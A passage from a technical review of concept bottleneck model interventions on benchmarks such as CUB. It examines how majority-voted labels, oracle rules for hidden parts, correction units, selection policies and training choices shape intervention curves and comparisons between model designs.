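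The audit also makes the concept accuracies near 95% less impressive. If the workers' labels were right, an encoder that reported exactly what each photograph showed would match the voted labels only 82% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that an encoder can score much higher only by predicting what is typical of the species. The argument is weaker if many of the workers' labels are wrong, because an accurate encoder could then match the vote more often than the workers did. They support their conclusion with two tests of where in the photograph the evidence for a concept comes from.

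### The head as evidence for the tail

For the location test, Saralajew and colleagues built a restricted model in which each concept score depends on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. A probe predicting species from these scores reached 43% accuracy, compared with 72% for a similar model that could use the whole image. With patches 17 and 9 pixels wide, accuracy fell to 32% and 16%. Most of the species information in the ordinary model's concept scores therefore came from outside any one small patch. Concept accuracy fell less, from 95.8% with the whole image to 90.4% with the largest patches.

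The 43% result is close to the 37.5% that the workers' labels support. The match may be a coincidence, because the restricted model had learned from voted labels, and a complete list of voted labels supports 100%. When the restricted model was trained on per-image labels instead, the probe reached only 25%.

Because each score comes from one patch, the researchers could check whether the patch was near the right part of the bird. They counted a hit if the patch lay within about 34 pixels of the part, in an image 224 pixels wide. They included only concepts that were present, that the model had predicted correctly and whose part was visible.

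| Part of the bird | Hits, voted labels | Hits, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

After training on voted labels, the model mostly used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. This is probably because the head is the best clue to the species, and the species determines the voted label for the tail, so training doesn't reward the model for looking at the tail itself. Per-image labels reduced this reliance on the head, but tails and legs remained hard to locate with either kind of label.

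In the second test, the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes and measured how much the concept's score fell. In the CEM, it fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the described part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user watching the concept scores would have seen almost no change to explain the new species.

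The restricted model responded much more strongly, with an average fall of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1. Blurring the head lowered the score for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the score for their concepts by only 0.135. All the models in this test were trained on majority-voted labels, so it cannot show how much of the CEM's weak response was due to the voting.

Bader and colleagues also tested the encoders by generating bird pictures with one feature changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Their collection has 38,400 pictures of 33 species. CBMs trained on majority-voted labels detected the new feature in 34–41% of cases, and in nearly half of cases they still predicted the feature it had replaced. Volunteers identified the new feature 94% of the time.

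Per-image labels did not solve the problem. CBMs trained on them predicted the old feature less often, though still in 26–33% of cases, and detected the new one only 27–33% of the time. Part of the improvement may come from a greater tendency to predict "absent". Real blue jays always have blue crowns, so an encoder can learn to predict crown colour from the species even when each photograph has its own labels.

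### What the audit implies for the end of the curve

Saralajew and colleagues ran no interventions, so any conclusion about the intervention curve must be inferred from their numbers. The inference is fairly direct for a CBM, because f receives only the concept labels once an oracle has corrected every concept. If those are the workers' labels, f receives the same information as the classifiers that reached 37.5%.

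The CBM trained on per-image labels starts at 58.2% accuracy, and correcting all its concepts would probably lower that by about 20 points or more. The CBM trained on voted labels starts at 72.6% and could rise to 100%, a gain of up to 27 points. The expected drop with per-image labels is consistent with the 2023 runs without majority voting, in which random corrections failed to reduce the error.

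A CBM can start above 37.5% because of leakage, which a correction removes by replacing a score with a single present-or-absent value. The 37.5% estimate is the best result from three kinds of classifier, and a better classifier might score somewhat higher with the same labels. The estimate doesn't apply to the CEM, whose corrected vectors still contain information from the photograph.

A second inference is that f can be less accurate with a person's answers than with the oracle's, even when the person makes no mistakes. Under independent training, f learns from voted labels that "black wing" means "belongs to a species that usually has black wings", but a person looking at a photograph reports whether this bird has a black wing. In the invented case with two species, f trained on voted labels would be right 100% of the time with the oracle and 70% of the time with a person who reported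 exactly what each photograph showed.

### Parts hidden from view

Some of these disagreements arise because the photograph doesn't show the part in question. Koh and colleagues foresaw this and used CUB's record of which parts are visible, but their paper describes how they used it in two ways. According to the appendix, they set hidden concepts to 0, but according to the main text, they replaced a value only if the concept was visible.

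Suppose the model gives "black wing" a probability of 0.9 for a black tern whose wings are out of view. If the oracle skips hidden parts, the value stays at 0.9, as it would if a user left the question unanswered. If the oracle sets hidden parts to 0, this wrongly indicates to the model that the wing isn't black. With neither rule, the oracle raises the value to 1, even though nobody could see the wing in the image.

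In 2023, Shin and colleagues described setting hidden concepts to 0 as common practice. They traced a sevenfold rise in error to this practice. Skipping hidden parts would have avoided most of that rise.

A reader can often infer which rule a paper's code followed from the error at the end of the intervention curve. If the oracle skips hidden parts, the encoder's mistakes about them remain, and some errors should persist after full correction. If it sets them to 0, the error should be higher still. Shin and colleagues report 0% error on CUB after full correction, which is hard to explain unless the oracle in that experiment also supplied voted values for hidden parts. The same reasoning applies to any later paper whose CUB curve ends at or very near 100% accuracy.

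Skipping hidden parts is the fairest of the three options, but it would not remove most of the mismatch. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements that Saralajew and colleagues counted, the worker had marked the concept as present and the majority vote changed it to absent. The part was visible in most of these cases, so the oracle would still replace what the worker saw with the voted label.

### How much of the disagreement is error

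The argument for majority voting is that individual workers' labels are poor. Saralajew and colleagues give an example in which a worker labelled a bird's body and tail although the photograph shows only its head. Collins and colleagues asked several people about the same photographs and found that their answers varied widely, especially on wing shape and wing pattern. They consider the species averages a suitable but not definitive approximation to the truth.

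The counts in the invented case fit this explanation just as well. Suppose every bird of species A has a black wing, no bird of species B does, and workers answer wrongly 30% of the time. The counts would again be seven of ten for A and three of ten for B. The voted labels would be correct, and a careful expert looking at each photograph would supply the same values as the oracle. The gain of 35 points would then be real, and the gain of 5 would badly understate what the expert could achieve. We cannot tell from the labels alone whether workers made mistakes or birds of the same species differ.

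CUB's labels probably contain both real variation and error. Agreement rises only from 82% to 84% when just the definite labels are counted, which suggests that careless guesses are not the main cause of disagreement, although a worker can be certain and wrong. Saralajew and colleagues also found that a CBM trained on the workers' labels agreed with those labels 80% of the time but with the voted labels 84% of the time. This could happen if the encoder averaged out the workers' mistakes, or if it recognised the species and predicted its usual features.

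The obvious remedy is to relabel the photographs. Collins and colleagues did this for part of the CUB test set and released the result as CUB-S. They recruited 89 people online, who each labelled two photographs for all 28 concept groups, for a total of 4,984 answers. Participants could divide their confidence among several options, such as 70% for a dagger-shaped beak and 30% for a pointed one.

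When the researchers used these answers to correct CEMs, some corrections helped and others made the prediction worse. Even when a program with access to the true species chose the order of the corrections, accuracy rose quickly and then fell with the last ones. About half the photographs were ones that both CBMs and CEMs had consistently misclassified, so the results are probably worse than they would be on a random sample.

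Participants also gave a substantial share of their confidence to attributes left out of the usual set of 112 concepts. An expert who could use all the attributes might therefore supply more information than any of these experiments allowed.

Still, the new labels came from ordinary online participants. None of these studies had bird experts relabel the photographs, so we don't know how accurate a CBM would be with expert corrections. Its accuracy would probably fall between the 37.5% reached with single workers' labels and the 100% reached with voted labels, a very wide range for the benchmark behind most published curves. Researchers could at least show how much their own result depends on the choice of labels by correcting the same trained model twice, once with voted labels and once with per-image labels.

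### Datasets with labels for each example

Corrections can help even when the concept labels aren't majority-voted, as they did on the knee x-rays, although those labels overlap with the severity grade. In other datasets, the labels recorded for each example almost completely determine the answer. Collins and colleagues, for example, had models predict "no finding" on the CheXpert chest x-rays from 13 other labels, such as whether the scan shows a particular abnormality. The answer follows nearly by definition, so a high endpoint would be unsurprising. Even with per-image labels, the endpoint depends on how closely the concepts define the task.

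Text datasets avoid the problem of hidden parts more neatly. In CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews, each review has its own concept labels, which can be positive, negative or unknown. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) describes a version in which "waiting time" is unknown in 6,933 of 8,113 reviews. The unknown label separates reviews that don't mention the wait from those that complain about it. CUB labels concepts only as present or absent, so it has no label for a wing that isn't visible.

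The paper works through one example, a review for which the model had misjudged two concepts, waiting time and waiting area. Replacing the model's values with those from ChatGPT corrected the predicted rating. One review is too few to tell how often this works, and ChatGPT also mislabelled a concept, which a person then had to correct.

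## Experiments on the unit of correction: single concepts, concept groups, single images and batches

The horizontal axis of an intervention curve shows the number of corrections, but what counts as one correction varies between papers. On CUB, one correction can cover a single yes-or-no concept, such as "black wing", out of 112, or a whole concept group, such as wing colour, out of 28. Each photograph can get the same number of corrections, or a batch of photographs can share a total. Shin and colleagues tested all four combinations on CUB.

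### One answer, several concepts

When the unit is a group, as in Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, one answer about wing colour sets several values. If the answer is "black", the program sets "black wing" to 1 and the other wing colours to 0. When the unit is a single concept, the person answers a yes-or-no question. A "no" to "brown wing" sets only that value, even though anyone who has looked at the wing probably knows its colour.

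The 28 groups contain four concepts on average, so ten corrections replace about 40 values if each covers a group and ten if each covers a single concept. Correcting one concept at a time, Shin and colleagues needed 43 corrections in random order, or 12 ranked by uncertainty, to halve the task error. The table adds their counts for groups, and its last column converts groups into concepts at four per group.

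| Order | Single concepts | Groups | Groups converted to concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43 of 112 | 11 of 28 | about 44 |
| Uncertainty ranking | 12 of 112 | 7 of 28 | about 28 |

When concepts are corrected in random order, grouping them cuts the number of questions a person answers by three-quarters, but halving the error still takes about the same number of replaced values. With uncertainty ranking, halving the error takes more than twice as many replaced values by group as it does individually. The conversion from groups to values is approximate because groups differ in size, but the result fits Shin and colleagues' comparison at an equal budget, in which individual correction reduced the error more under every policy except random order.

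Values from different groups may give the model more information than values from the same group. Ranking groups also loses precision, because a group's score is the average of its concepts' scores. One very uncertain wing colour may raise the average only slightly if the model has confidently ruled out the others.

A good policy also looks less valuable when the unit is a concept group instead of a single concept. Random order needs 3.6 times as many corrections as uncertainty ranking with single concepts, but only 1.6 times as many with groups.

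Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) build concept groups into their model, CREAM, in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*. CREAM makes the probabilities within a group of mutually exclusive concepts add up to 1, so setting "summer" to true for a picture of clothing also sets "winter" and "mild seasons" to false. On CUB, which they divide into 27 groups, correcting about 20 groups raised accuracy as much as correcting almost 90 individual concepts. Twenty groups of average size contain about 83 concepts, so grouping mostly reduced the number of questions rather than the number of concepts corrected, as it did for Shin and colleagues when corrections were made in random order.

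With CUB's voted labels, a group may not have exactly one option marked present. If workers label a species' wings brown in 40% of photographs, grey in 35% and black in 25%, no colour gets a majority and all three are marked absent. A person who answers "brown" and an oracle using the voted labels would then set the concepts to different values.

CREAM can also leave fewer concepts to correct. On one set of clothing pictures, only six of its eight concepts feed directly into the label, and Kalampalikis and colleagues drew CREAM's random corrections from those six. Its curve peaks after six corrections partly because none were made to the other two concepts.

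### Choosing the next concept

A selection policy scores each uncorrected concept and corrects the one with the highest score next. In the sparrow model from the first section, different policies can select different concepts. Suppose a bird has a striped chest and a crested head, and its warm-colored eyebrow and white throat together contribute −0.5 towards Savannah sparrow. The model gives "striped chest" a probability of 0.3 and a weight of 2.0, and "crested head" a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1. The sum is −0.5 + 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.15, which makes Savannah 54% likely.

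In the table, ĉᵢ is the predicted probability of concept i, cᵢ its true value and ŷ the predicted distribution over labels. ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the label predictions after setting the concept to 0 or 1. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The abbreviations come from Shin and colleagues.

| Policy | Score | Striped chest | Crested head |
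|---|---|---|---|
| Concept uncertainty (UCP) | H(ĉᵢ) | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Contribution to the label (CCTP) | Σⱼ abs(ĉᵢ · ∂fⱼ/∂ĉᵢ) | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Expected change in the label (ECTP) | (1 − ĉᵢ)·KL(ŷ₀, ŷ) + ĉᵢ·KL(ŷ₁, ŷ) | 0.086 | 0.0003 |
| Expected fall in label uncertainty (EUDTP) | H(ŷ) − (1 − ĉᵢ)·H(ŷ₀) − ĉᵢ·H(ŷ₁) | 0.083 | 0.0003 |
| True concept error (LCP) | abs(ĉᵢ − cᵢ) | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The EUDTP formula here follows Shin and colleagues' description in words. Their printed formula has the opposite sign, which would put the least useful concept first.

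Uncertainty ranking picks the crest, which hardly affects the label, while all the other policies pick the chest. Yet on CUB, twenty corrections ordered by uncertainty lowered the task error by more than 16 percentage points, against less than 4 in random order. On the SkinCon skin images, ranking by expected change did best among the policies a user could follow, though its lead over random order was smaller. Good results with one set-up don't always carry over to another. Ranking by the expected fall in label uncertainty did worse than random order on bird models trained sequentially or jointly, and ranking by contribution did no better than random order when concepts were corrected in groups.

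Ranking by true concept error beat the other policies in the main comparison, but it requires the true value of every concept before the first question, and a program that had those values would not need to ask. The resulting curve is useful only as a loose upper bound on what better ranking might achieve. The policy would still correct a large error first even if the concept had almost no weight, and Shin and colleagues warn that it may not be the best policy for jointly trained models, whose label predictor f never learned from true concept values. A person who reads the whole list and fixes the worst mistake comes close to this policy, but has to check 112 values to make what is plotted as one correction.

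Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine three considerations in one score:

score = α · uncertainty + β · influence − γ · cost

The weights α, β and γ are tuned on a validation set. Influence is the absolute difference between the current probability of the predicted label and its average probability after an answer, so upward and downward changes can cancel. In the sparrow example, learning about the chest would move the probability of Savannah from 54% to either 82% or 39%. The model assigns these two outcomes probabilities of 30% and 70%, so the average is 52% and the influence is only about 0.02.

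Chauhan and colleagues describe CUB as having 28 multiple-choice concepts and compare their policy with a fixed order learned on validation data. They report a gain from five questions of 5–10% over competitive baselines in the abstract, and of 20–25% over any fixed order in the results section. They also plot a "skyline", which uses the true label of each test image to find the next concept that helps most. The skyline is only an approximate upper limit because it is computed one step ahead, and adding some concepts lowers its accuracy.

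One of their examples suggests that simulations may exaggerate the value of such policies. For a bird photographed with its wings closed, the fixed order selects bill shape and wing colour, which are fairly easy to see. The new policy selects the colour under the tail, which is in shadow, and the shape of the wings. The oracle can supply both of these labels because it looks up the voted labels for the species, but a person with the same photograph might be unable to judge either. A model is often least certain about parts that aren't clearly visible, so uncertainty ranking may outperform random order by less when people give the answers.

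### A budget for each image or for the batch

With a single-image budget, every test image gets the same number of corrections. This suits a system that receives images one at a time. With a batch budget, the program ranks concepts across a set of images, so one image may get forty corrections and another none. A hospital with a queue of scans could use a batch budget.

Suppose a model classifies eight of ten photographs correctly and needs five corrections to fix each of the other two. Making one correction per photograph leaves accuracy at 80%. If the same ten corrections can be distributed freely across the batch, they can all go to the two misclassified photographs, which raises accuracy to 100%. Both results would be plotted at "one correction per image" on the axis, although for the batch that figure is an average.

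On CUB, Shin and colleagues found that batch budgets did at least as well as single-image budgets and usually better, whether the unit was a single concept or a concept group. Only ranking by contribution gave similar results under both budgets, which they attribute to their linear f, in which a concept has the same weight for every image. Batch ranking requires scores to be comparable between images. If the model is overconfident about blurred photographs, for instance, the policy may correct too few concepts in them.

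Another way to divide a budget is to choose which images a person should look at. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023) flag an image if the model's internal encoding of it is close to those of known mistakes. Their measure, normalized relative improvement, is the gain in accuracy divided by the gap between the original accuracy and the highest reachable accuracy.

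On CUB, correcting the flagged images achieved 76% of the possible improvement, compared with 70% for images flagged by the model's confidence in its label and 34% for images flagged at random. Using the model's confidence alone therefore gave most of the advantage over random flagging. A method that flags more images will usually fix more of them, so a fair comparison also needs the number flagged. Steinmann and colleagues then ranked the concept groups within the flagged images by expected change. Correcting ten groups gave about 60% of the maximum improvement, and corrections beyond 19 groups added almost nothing.

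### The cost of a question

A count of corrections leaves out both the computer's time and the person's. Ranking by expected change requires running f twice for each concept, which gives a total cost of

τ_g + (2k + 2)·τ_f + n·τ_i

for k concepts and n corrections. Here τ_g and τ_f are the times for one run of the concept encoder g and of f, and τ_i is the time a person needs for one correction. Shin and colleagues measured 18.7 milliseconds for g and 0.03 for f on a graphics card. With 112 concepts, the computing takes about 26 milliseconds. They estimate a person's time from CUB's annotation records at 0.7 seconds per concept, so computing time made no difference to the order of the policies. When they allowed for differences between concepts, they found that ranking by expected change tended to pick concepts that took workers longer to label.

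The 0.7 seconds comes from dividing the time workers spent on a group by the number of concepts in it. This probably understates the time a separate yes-or-no question takes, because the person still has to find the wing and look at it. That can change which unit is faster. With uncertainty ranking, halving the error took 12 single concepts or 7 groups, so groups are faster if one group answer takes less than about 1.7 times as long as a yes-or-no answer. If a group of four took four times as long, the 12 single questions would take about 8 seconds and the 7 group questions about 20.

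In medicine, the cost of labelling a concept also depends on who can label it. For the CheXpert chest x-rays, Chauhan and colleagues consulted domain experts and gave each concept a cost of 1, 3 or 10, depending on how hard it is to label. They rescaled the costs so that all 13 concepts together cost 100, and plotted performance against total cost, so one of the hardest concepts counts as much as ten of the easiest. Their policy did better when its score included these costs.

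### When the order decides whether corrections help

In *TRACE*, the brain-tumour study, corrections in random order made the model worse. The study summarises a curve with an Ordered Intervention Score, the average macro-F1 after one to eight corrections:

OIS = (1/8) · [F(1) + F(2) + … + F(8)]

The uncorrected model scored 0.477. The average score was 0.576 when the program corrected the most useful concepts first and 0.392 when it picked concepts at random. With random picks, the score fell below that of the uncorrected model once the program had corrected more than two concepts.

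The paper's explanation is that correcting only some of several related concepts can make them inconsistent. In an invented example, a tumour grows from 10 to 12 cubic centimetres, or by 20%, which counts as stable disease. The model overestimates the volumes as 20 and 24 but still gets the growth right. If an oracle corrects only the first volume, to 10, the model recomputes the growth as 140%, far above the 40% threshold for progression, and may change a correct label to a wrong one. Correcting the second volume as well brings the growth back to 20%.

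The ordered result is probably optimistic because the program ranked concepts by how much correcting each one alone raised the score on the same patients it then used for the test. Koh and colleagues avoided this problem on the knee X-rays by learning the order from separate validation data.

An appendix to *TRACE* reports a run with up to six corrections in which the score stayed at 0.481 with ordered corrections but fell from 0.481 to 0.392 with random ones. The ordered corrections brought no benefit in that run, which conflicts with the rising curve in the main text. A gap between two policies can come entirely from the worse one losing accuracy, so a paper should also plot the uncorrected score.

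### Using one correction on several images

Steinmann and colleagues add a memory that stores each correction with the encoding of the image it came from, so that the model doesn't repeat a corrected mistake on similar images. For a new image, the program finds the closest stored mistake. If the distance is below a threshold, it applies the same correction without asking anyone. They use the highest threshold at which reused corrections don't lower accuracy on the training data.

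On CUB, the memory raised accuracy from 64.8% to 69.1%. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7% on the photographs that received a stored correction, but most photographs had no close enough match. This was an easy test of similarity, because the new photographs were copies of the corrected ones with blur, noise or changed colours. The voted labels also help, since a full correction for one bird is right for every other bird of its species.

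The tests on handwritten digits used new images. One model had to tell odd digits from even ones after training with 95% of the nines removed. A memory of stored corrections raised its accuracy from 91.2% to 94.0%, while further training on the same corrections reached 91.8%. On coloured digits, where colour had misled the model during training, the memory raised accuracy from 68.6% to 74.9%, but further training reached 88.1%. A memory is easier to inspect and undo than further training, but it was not always more accurate.

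### Which curves can share an axis

Two intervention curves can be compared directly if each step along the horizontal axis requires the same work from the person and the oracle uses the same kind of labels in both. Curves for different policies on the same model usually meet these conditions. Curves that rank by true concept error or use the true label can be shown alongside them, but only as upper bounds on performance.

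Comparing a group curve with a concept curve requires converting one unit to the other. For a random order, multiplying the number of groups by their average size works well, as the match between 11 groups and 43 concepts shows. This doesn't work for a ranked order, because ranking groups selects different concepts from ranking concepts one by one, and no other conversion exists, so the researcher has to rerun the experiment with the other unit.

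Single-image and batch curves can share an axis of average corrections per image if they come from the same model and the aim is to compare budgets. If one model has a batch budget and the other a single-image budget, the gap between their curves reflects both the model and the budget. When corrections are reused, the axis needs to include those already in memory, or the curve will seem to improve without any human work. Models that update other concepts after a correction can share an axis with models that don't if the axis shows the number of answers the person gave, not the number of values that changed.

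Plotting the percentage of concepts corrected still leaves the unit of correction ambiguous. On CUB, 25% can mean 28 yes-or-no questions about single concepts or seven questions about concept groups.

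## Head-to-head comparisons of model designs, and what makes them unfair

A paper that proposes a new design usually compares it with a plain CBM, a CEM and one or two other models. Even when the curves share an axis and an oracle, the models behind them can differ in several ways. A gap between the curves may come from the design, or from the values the program writes in, the inputs the label predictor f received in training, the length of training or the list of concepts. In two of the comparisons below, one of these other differences changed accuracy by more than the proposed method did.

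### The value that replaces a prediction

When a CBM passes logits to f, researchers usually correct a concept with Koh and colleagues' percentile rule, which sets its logit to the 95th percentile for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

This rule can weaken a prediction that was already right. Suppose the 95th percentile for "striped chest" is 4 and the model has given a striped bird a logit of 6. "Correcting" the concept to present lowers the logit to 4, so f receives less evidence of stripes. The problem is worse for rare concepts. The usual CUB list keeps concepts that are present in at least ten of the 200 species, so the rarest apply to about 5% of photographs. About 95% of the training logits for such a concept come from birds without the feature, which puts the 95th percentile near the border between absent and present. When the oracle marks the feature as present, the intervention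 may therefore set the logit to a value that gives f little evidence of it.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* objects to the rule because a concept's logits often form two clusters, one for each true value, and the right replacement depends on where those clusters lie. Its own design, the minimal CBM, adds a training penalty that pulls each concept's value towards +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. An intervention then sets the value to +3 or −3, which are values common in f's training inputs.

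In the joint bird models that Koh and colleagues trained, corrections helped the version that passed probabilities to f but not the one that passed logits. A researcher can use either version as a joint CBM baseline, and the choice largely determines whether the baseline's curve rises. Comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the written value, though, because f also learned from different inputs in each.

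A cleaner test keeps the trained model fixed and changes only the written value. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) ran this test on CUB with a model that updates related concepts after each correction. Corrections worked with the percentile rule but worked better with a rule designed for the model.

### Training on simulated corrections

A corrected value is most useful to f if f received similar values in training. The CEM's random corrections during training serve this purpose. In *Learning to Receive Help* (2023), Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues went further and introduced the intervention-aware CEM, or IntCEM. Singhi and colleagues give its prediction loss as

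L = [CE(f(ĉ), y) + γ^t · CE(f(c̃), y)] / (1 + γ^t)

CE is cross-entropy, ĉ is the predicted list of concepts, c̃ is the list after t corrections, and γ is a constant of at least 1. With γ = 1.1 and ten corrections, γ^t is about 2.6, so the loss after correction gets 72% of the weight. During training, the IntCEM also learns a policy for selecting which concept to ask about next.

Researchers disagree about whether a CEM used as a baseline should keep its random corrections during training. Vandenhirtz and colleagues switched them off so that no model in the comparison had explicit training for corrections. The CEM's curve then rose less than their own model's. They suggest that the CEM's embeddings, which are prone to leakage, adapt poorly to corrected values, but the missing training would explain the result just as well.

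*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* did the opposite, correcting a random 25% of concepts while training the CEM. On a version of CUB with 22 concepts, its own model approached the CEM's accuracy only after the oracle had corrected every concept. Both studies used a ResNet-18 image network and voted labels, but their concept lists and rival models differed, so the contrast does not prove that the random corrections caused the different results.

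Independent training is a less obvious form of practice for interventions, because f trains on the true concept values that an oracle later supplies. Singhi and colleagues tested several models with and without an extra network that updates the remaining concepts after each correction. The table gives the area under each accuracy curve, summed over all correction steps, so the numbers are comparable only within a dataset. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the researchers used eight concepts.

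| Model | CUB | CUB, with updates | CelebA | CelebA, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential CBM | 2460.8 | 2510.9 | 280.7 | 284.3 |
| Independent CBM | 2653.4 | 2678.3 | 280.2 | 282.1 |
| Joint CBM | 2580.3 | 2609.0 | 273.1 | 273.9 |
| CEM | 2521.4 | 2558.4 | 396.3 | 400.1 |

The sequential and independent CBMs share a concept encoder, so they differ only in the data used to train f. On CUB, switching from sequential to independent training added 193 to the area, almost four times the 50 that the update network added to the sequential model. Anyone who compared a new independent design with a sequential baseline could easily mistake a gain from the training scheme for a gain from the design.

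Vandenhirtz and colleagues ran into this problem despite their precaution. One of their baselines was an autoregressive CBM, which predicts each concept from the image and the preceding concepts. Its label predictor f was trained independently, on true concept values. This baseline matched or overtook their own design once the oracle had corrected nearly all the concepts, and they attribute this to the independent training.

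### Corrections that spread to other concepts

In a plain CBM, correcting "yellow primary color" leaves "yellow crown" as it was. The stochastic CBM of Vandenhirtz and colleagues updates both. It treats the concept logits as draws from a joint normal distribution with means μ and covariances Σ. If a correction moves the logit of concept i from μᵢ to η′ᵢ, the expected logit of concept j changes by

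(Σⱼᵢ / Σᵢᵢ) · (η′ᵢ − μᵢ)

Suppose the model gives "yellow primary color" a logit of 1 and "yellow crown" a logit of −0.5, a probability of 38%. Both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8. If the program uses the percentile rule and the 95th percentile is 0.5, confirming the yellow primary colour lowers its logit from 1 to 0.5. The crown's logit then falls by 0.4 and its probability drops to 29%, even though the user has supplied evidence for a yellow bird.

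Vandenhirtz and colleagues avoid this by letting the corrected logit move only in the right direction, and no further than the edge of a 99% confidence region around the prediction. For a single concept, that edge is about 2.6 standard deviations away. In the example, the crown's logit rises by 2.1 and its probability reaches 83%. f receives the corrected concept as a plain 1 under both rules, so the choice of rule affects only the other concepts.

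Before any corrections, their best version was 69.9% accurate on CUB, compared with 69.6% for the CEM and 67.7% for a hard CBM. It also gained more from the first few corrections than any baseline did. All the models used the same architecture choices, and the results are averages over ten training runs, so differences in image network or luck are unlikely to explain the lead.

Singhi and colleagues' update network does a similar job from outside the model and can be added to a trained model. On CUB, they appear to count corrections by concept group, so the 13 corrections their baseline CBM needed to reach 90% accuracy cover nearly half of the 28 groups. The baseline reached 93.9% with all groups corrected. It came close to this level after about 24 corrections without the update network and about 16 with it.

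Voted labels make such updates unusually easy, because a few correct answers can narrow down the species and, with it, all the remaining concepts. When each photograph has its own labels, a yellow back is weaker evidence that the crown is yellow, or even visible. The benefit probably extends beyond voted labels. Vandenhirtz and colleagues also tested their design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday images, using concept values that the image-and-text model CLIP had assigned to each image. The design again beat the baselines, although when the concepts to correct were chosen at random, the first gains in concept accuracy did not immediately improve class predictions.

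The order of corrections can also favour one design. If the least certain concept is corrected first, a model with more reliable probabilities makes better choices about which concepts to correct. On CUB, the expected calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, was 1.9% for the best stochastic CBM and 3.3% for the CEM. Singhi and colleagues found that when corrections came in random order, an update network trained on random corrections did clearly better than one trained on uncertainty ranking. A comparison that uses only one order may therefore favour a model trained on that order.

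Since an update network can be added to any of these models, researchers should also compare a design with built-in updates against baselines that have one. Otherwise the comparison shows that updates help, which researchers already know, but doesn't test whether the new way of making them is better.

### Backbone, training time and concept list

Galliamov and colleagues show how much routine training choices matter. Their joint CBM with soft concepts reached 70.8% species accuracy on CUB after 100 passes through the training data and 79.5% after 1,000, while concept accuracy hardly changed (95.6% and 95.7%). Replacing the model's Inception image network with a ResNet-18 lowered species accuracy to 68.3%. The method they were testing, a penalty on what the concepts encode about the image, added just under 2 points at 100 passes.

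Longer training alone would have changed the ranking in Galliamov and colleagues' main results. At 79.5%, the plain CBM would have beaten every concept-based model in the table, including the best regularised IntCEM at 77.8%. The model families also used different image networks and trained for between 100 and 300 epochs. Galliamov and colleagues defend their results as comparisons between each model and its own regularised version, which is reasonable, but the table can't show which family is best.

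The black-box baseline's accuracy on the 200 species varies even more between papers. It was 82.5% in Koh and colleagues' work, 77.4% in the work on minimal CBMs, 68.6% in the work on residual models and 91.9% in Galliamov and colleagues' work. A CBM with 75% accuracy would beat only one of these baselines.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* also ties the size of its black box to the concept list. To match the capacity of the paper's own model, the black box has a hidden layer with one unit per concept plus 20 more. Cutting the list from 112 concepts to 22 therefore shrank the black box, and its score fell from 68.6% to 64.8%, although the photographs and the task had not changed. The paper's own model scored 68.2% with 22 concepts, which is better than the smaller black box but not the larger one.

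The number of concepts can affect how two concept-based designs compare. In the same study, the CEM led the hard CBM by less than 1 point with 112 concepts (70.5% against 69.6%), but by 17 points with 22 concepts (64.8% against 47.9%). A hard CBM loses the information in the missing concepts, while the CEM's vectors can carry some of it from the image.

The order of the curves can change for the same reason. In the table of areas, the independent CBM did better than the CEM on CUB, where the concepts identify the species, but the CEM was far ahead on CelebA. The sequential CBM stayed below 38% accuracy on CelebA even after every concept was corrected, which Singhi and colleagues attribute to insufficient information in the concepts. Designs that let extra information through will therefore tend to be favoured when a paper tests only incomplete concept lists, and their main advantage will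 be hidden if it tests only complete ones.

### Accuracy that does not depend on the concepts

A side channel can give a model high accuracy from the start and leave a user with little influence over it. The residual stochastic CBM has such a channel in the form of extra units with no assigned meaning. It models these units and the concepts in one normal distribution, so that correcting a concept can also shift the extra units. The researchers trained it with an additional loss:

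L_int = E[ℓ(f(c, r′), y)]

Here c is the full list of true concept values, r′ is the state of the extra units after they adjust to c, and ℓ is the ordinary task loss. The model is therefore penalised if it still gets the label wrong when every concept is right.

On the 22-concept version of CUB, corrections improved the accuracy of models with 20 extra units whether or not training included L_int. With 500 extra units and no L_int, accuracy stayed almost flat as the oracle corrected more concepts, because f had learned to predict without relying on them. Adding L_int made accuracy rise strongly, much as it did with 20 units. Worse concept predictions did not cause the flat curve, since concept accuracy followed a similar path in all the models.

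This is also the most direct evidence here that training on corrections matters, because the two 500-unit versions had the same architecture and settings. Researchers who compared the version trained with L_int to someone else's side-channel model trained without it might credit their architecture with solving a problem that the loss had solved.

### Three recent comparisons

All three comparisons in this table use majority voting to prepare CUB, so none shows what the designs would gain from labels recorded for each photograph.

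| | *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* | Galliamov and colleagues | *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts used for CUB | 12 of 27 groups, chosen at random for each run | 112 | 112 or 22 |
| Image network | Same for all models | Same within each pair | Same for all models |
| Written value | Differs between designs | True concept values | Differs between designs |
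| Training on corrections | Not part of the new design | Same within each pair | New design and CEM only |
| Order of corrections | Least certain first, and random | Random groups | Random concepts |

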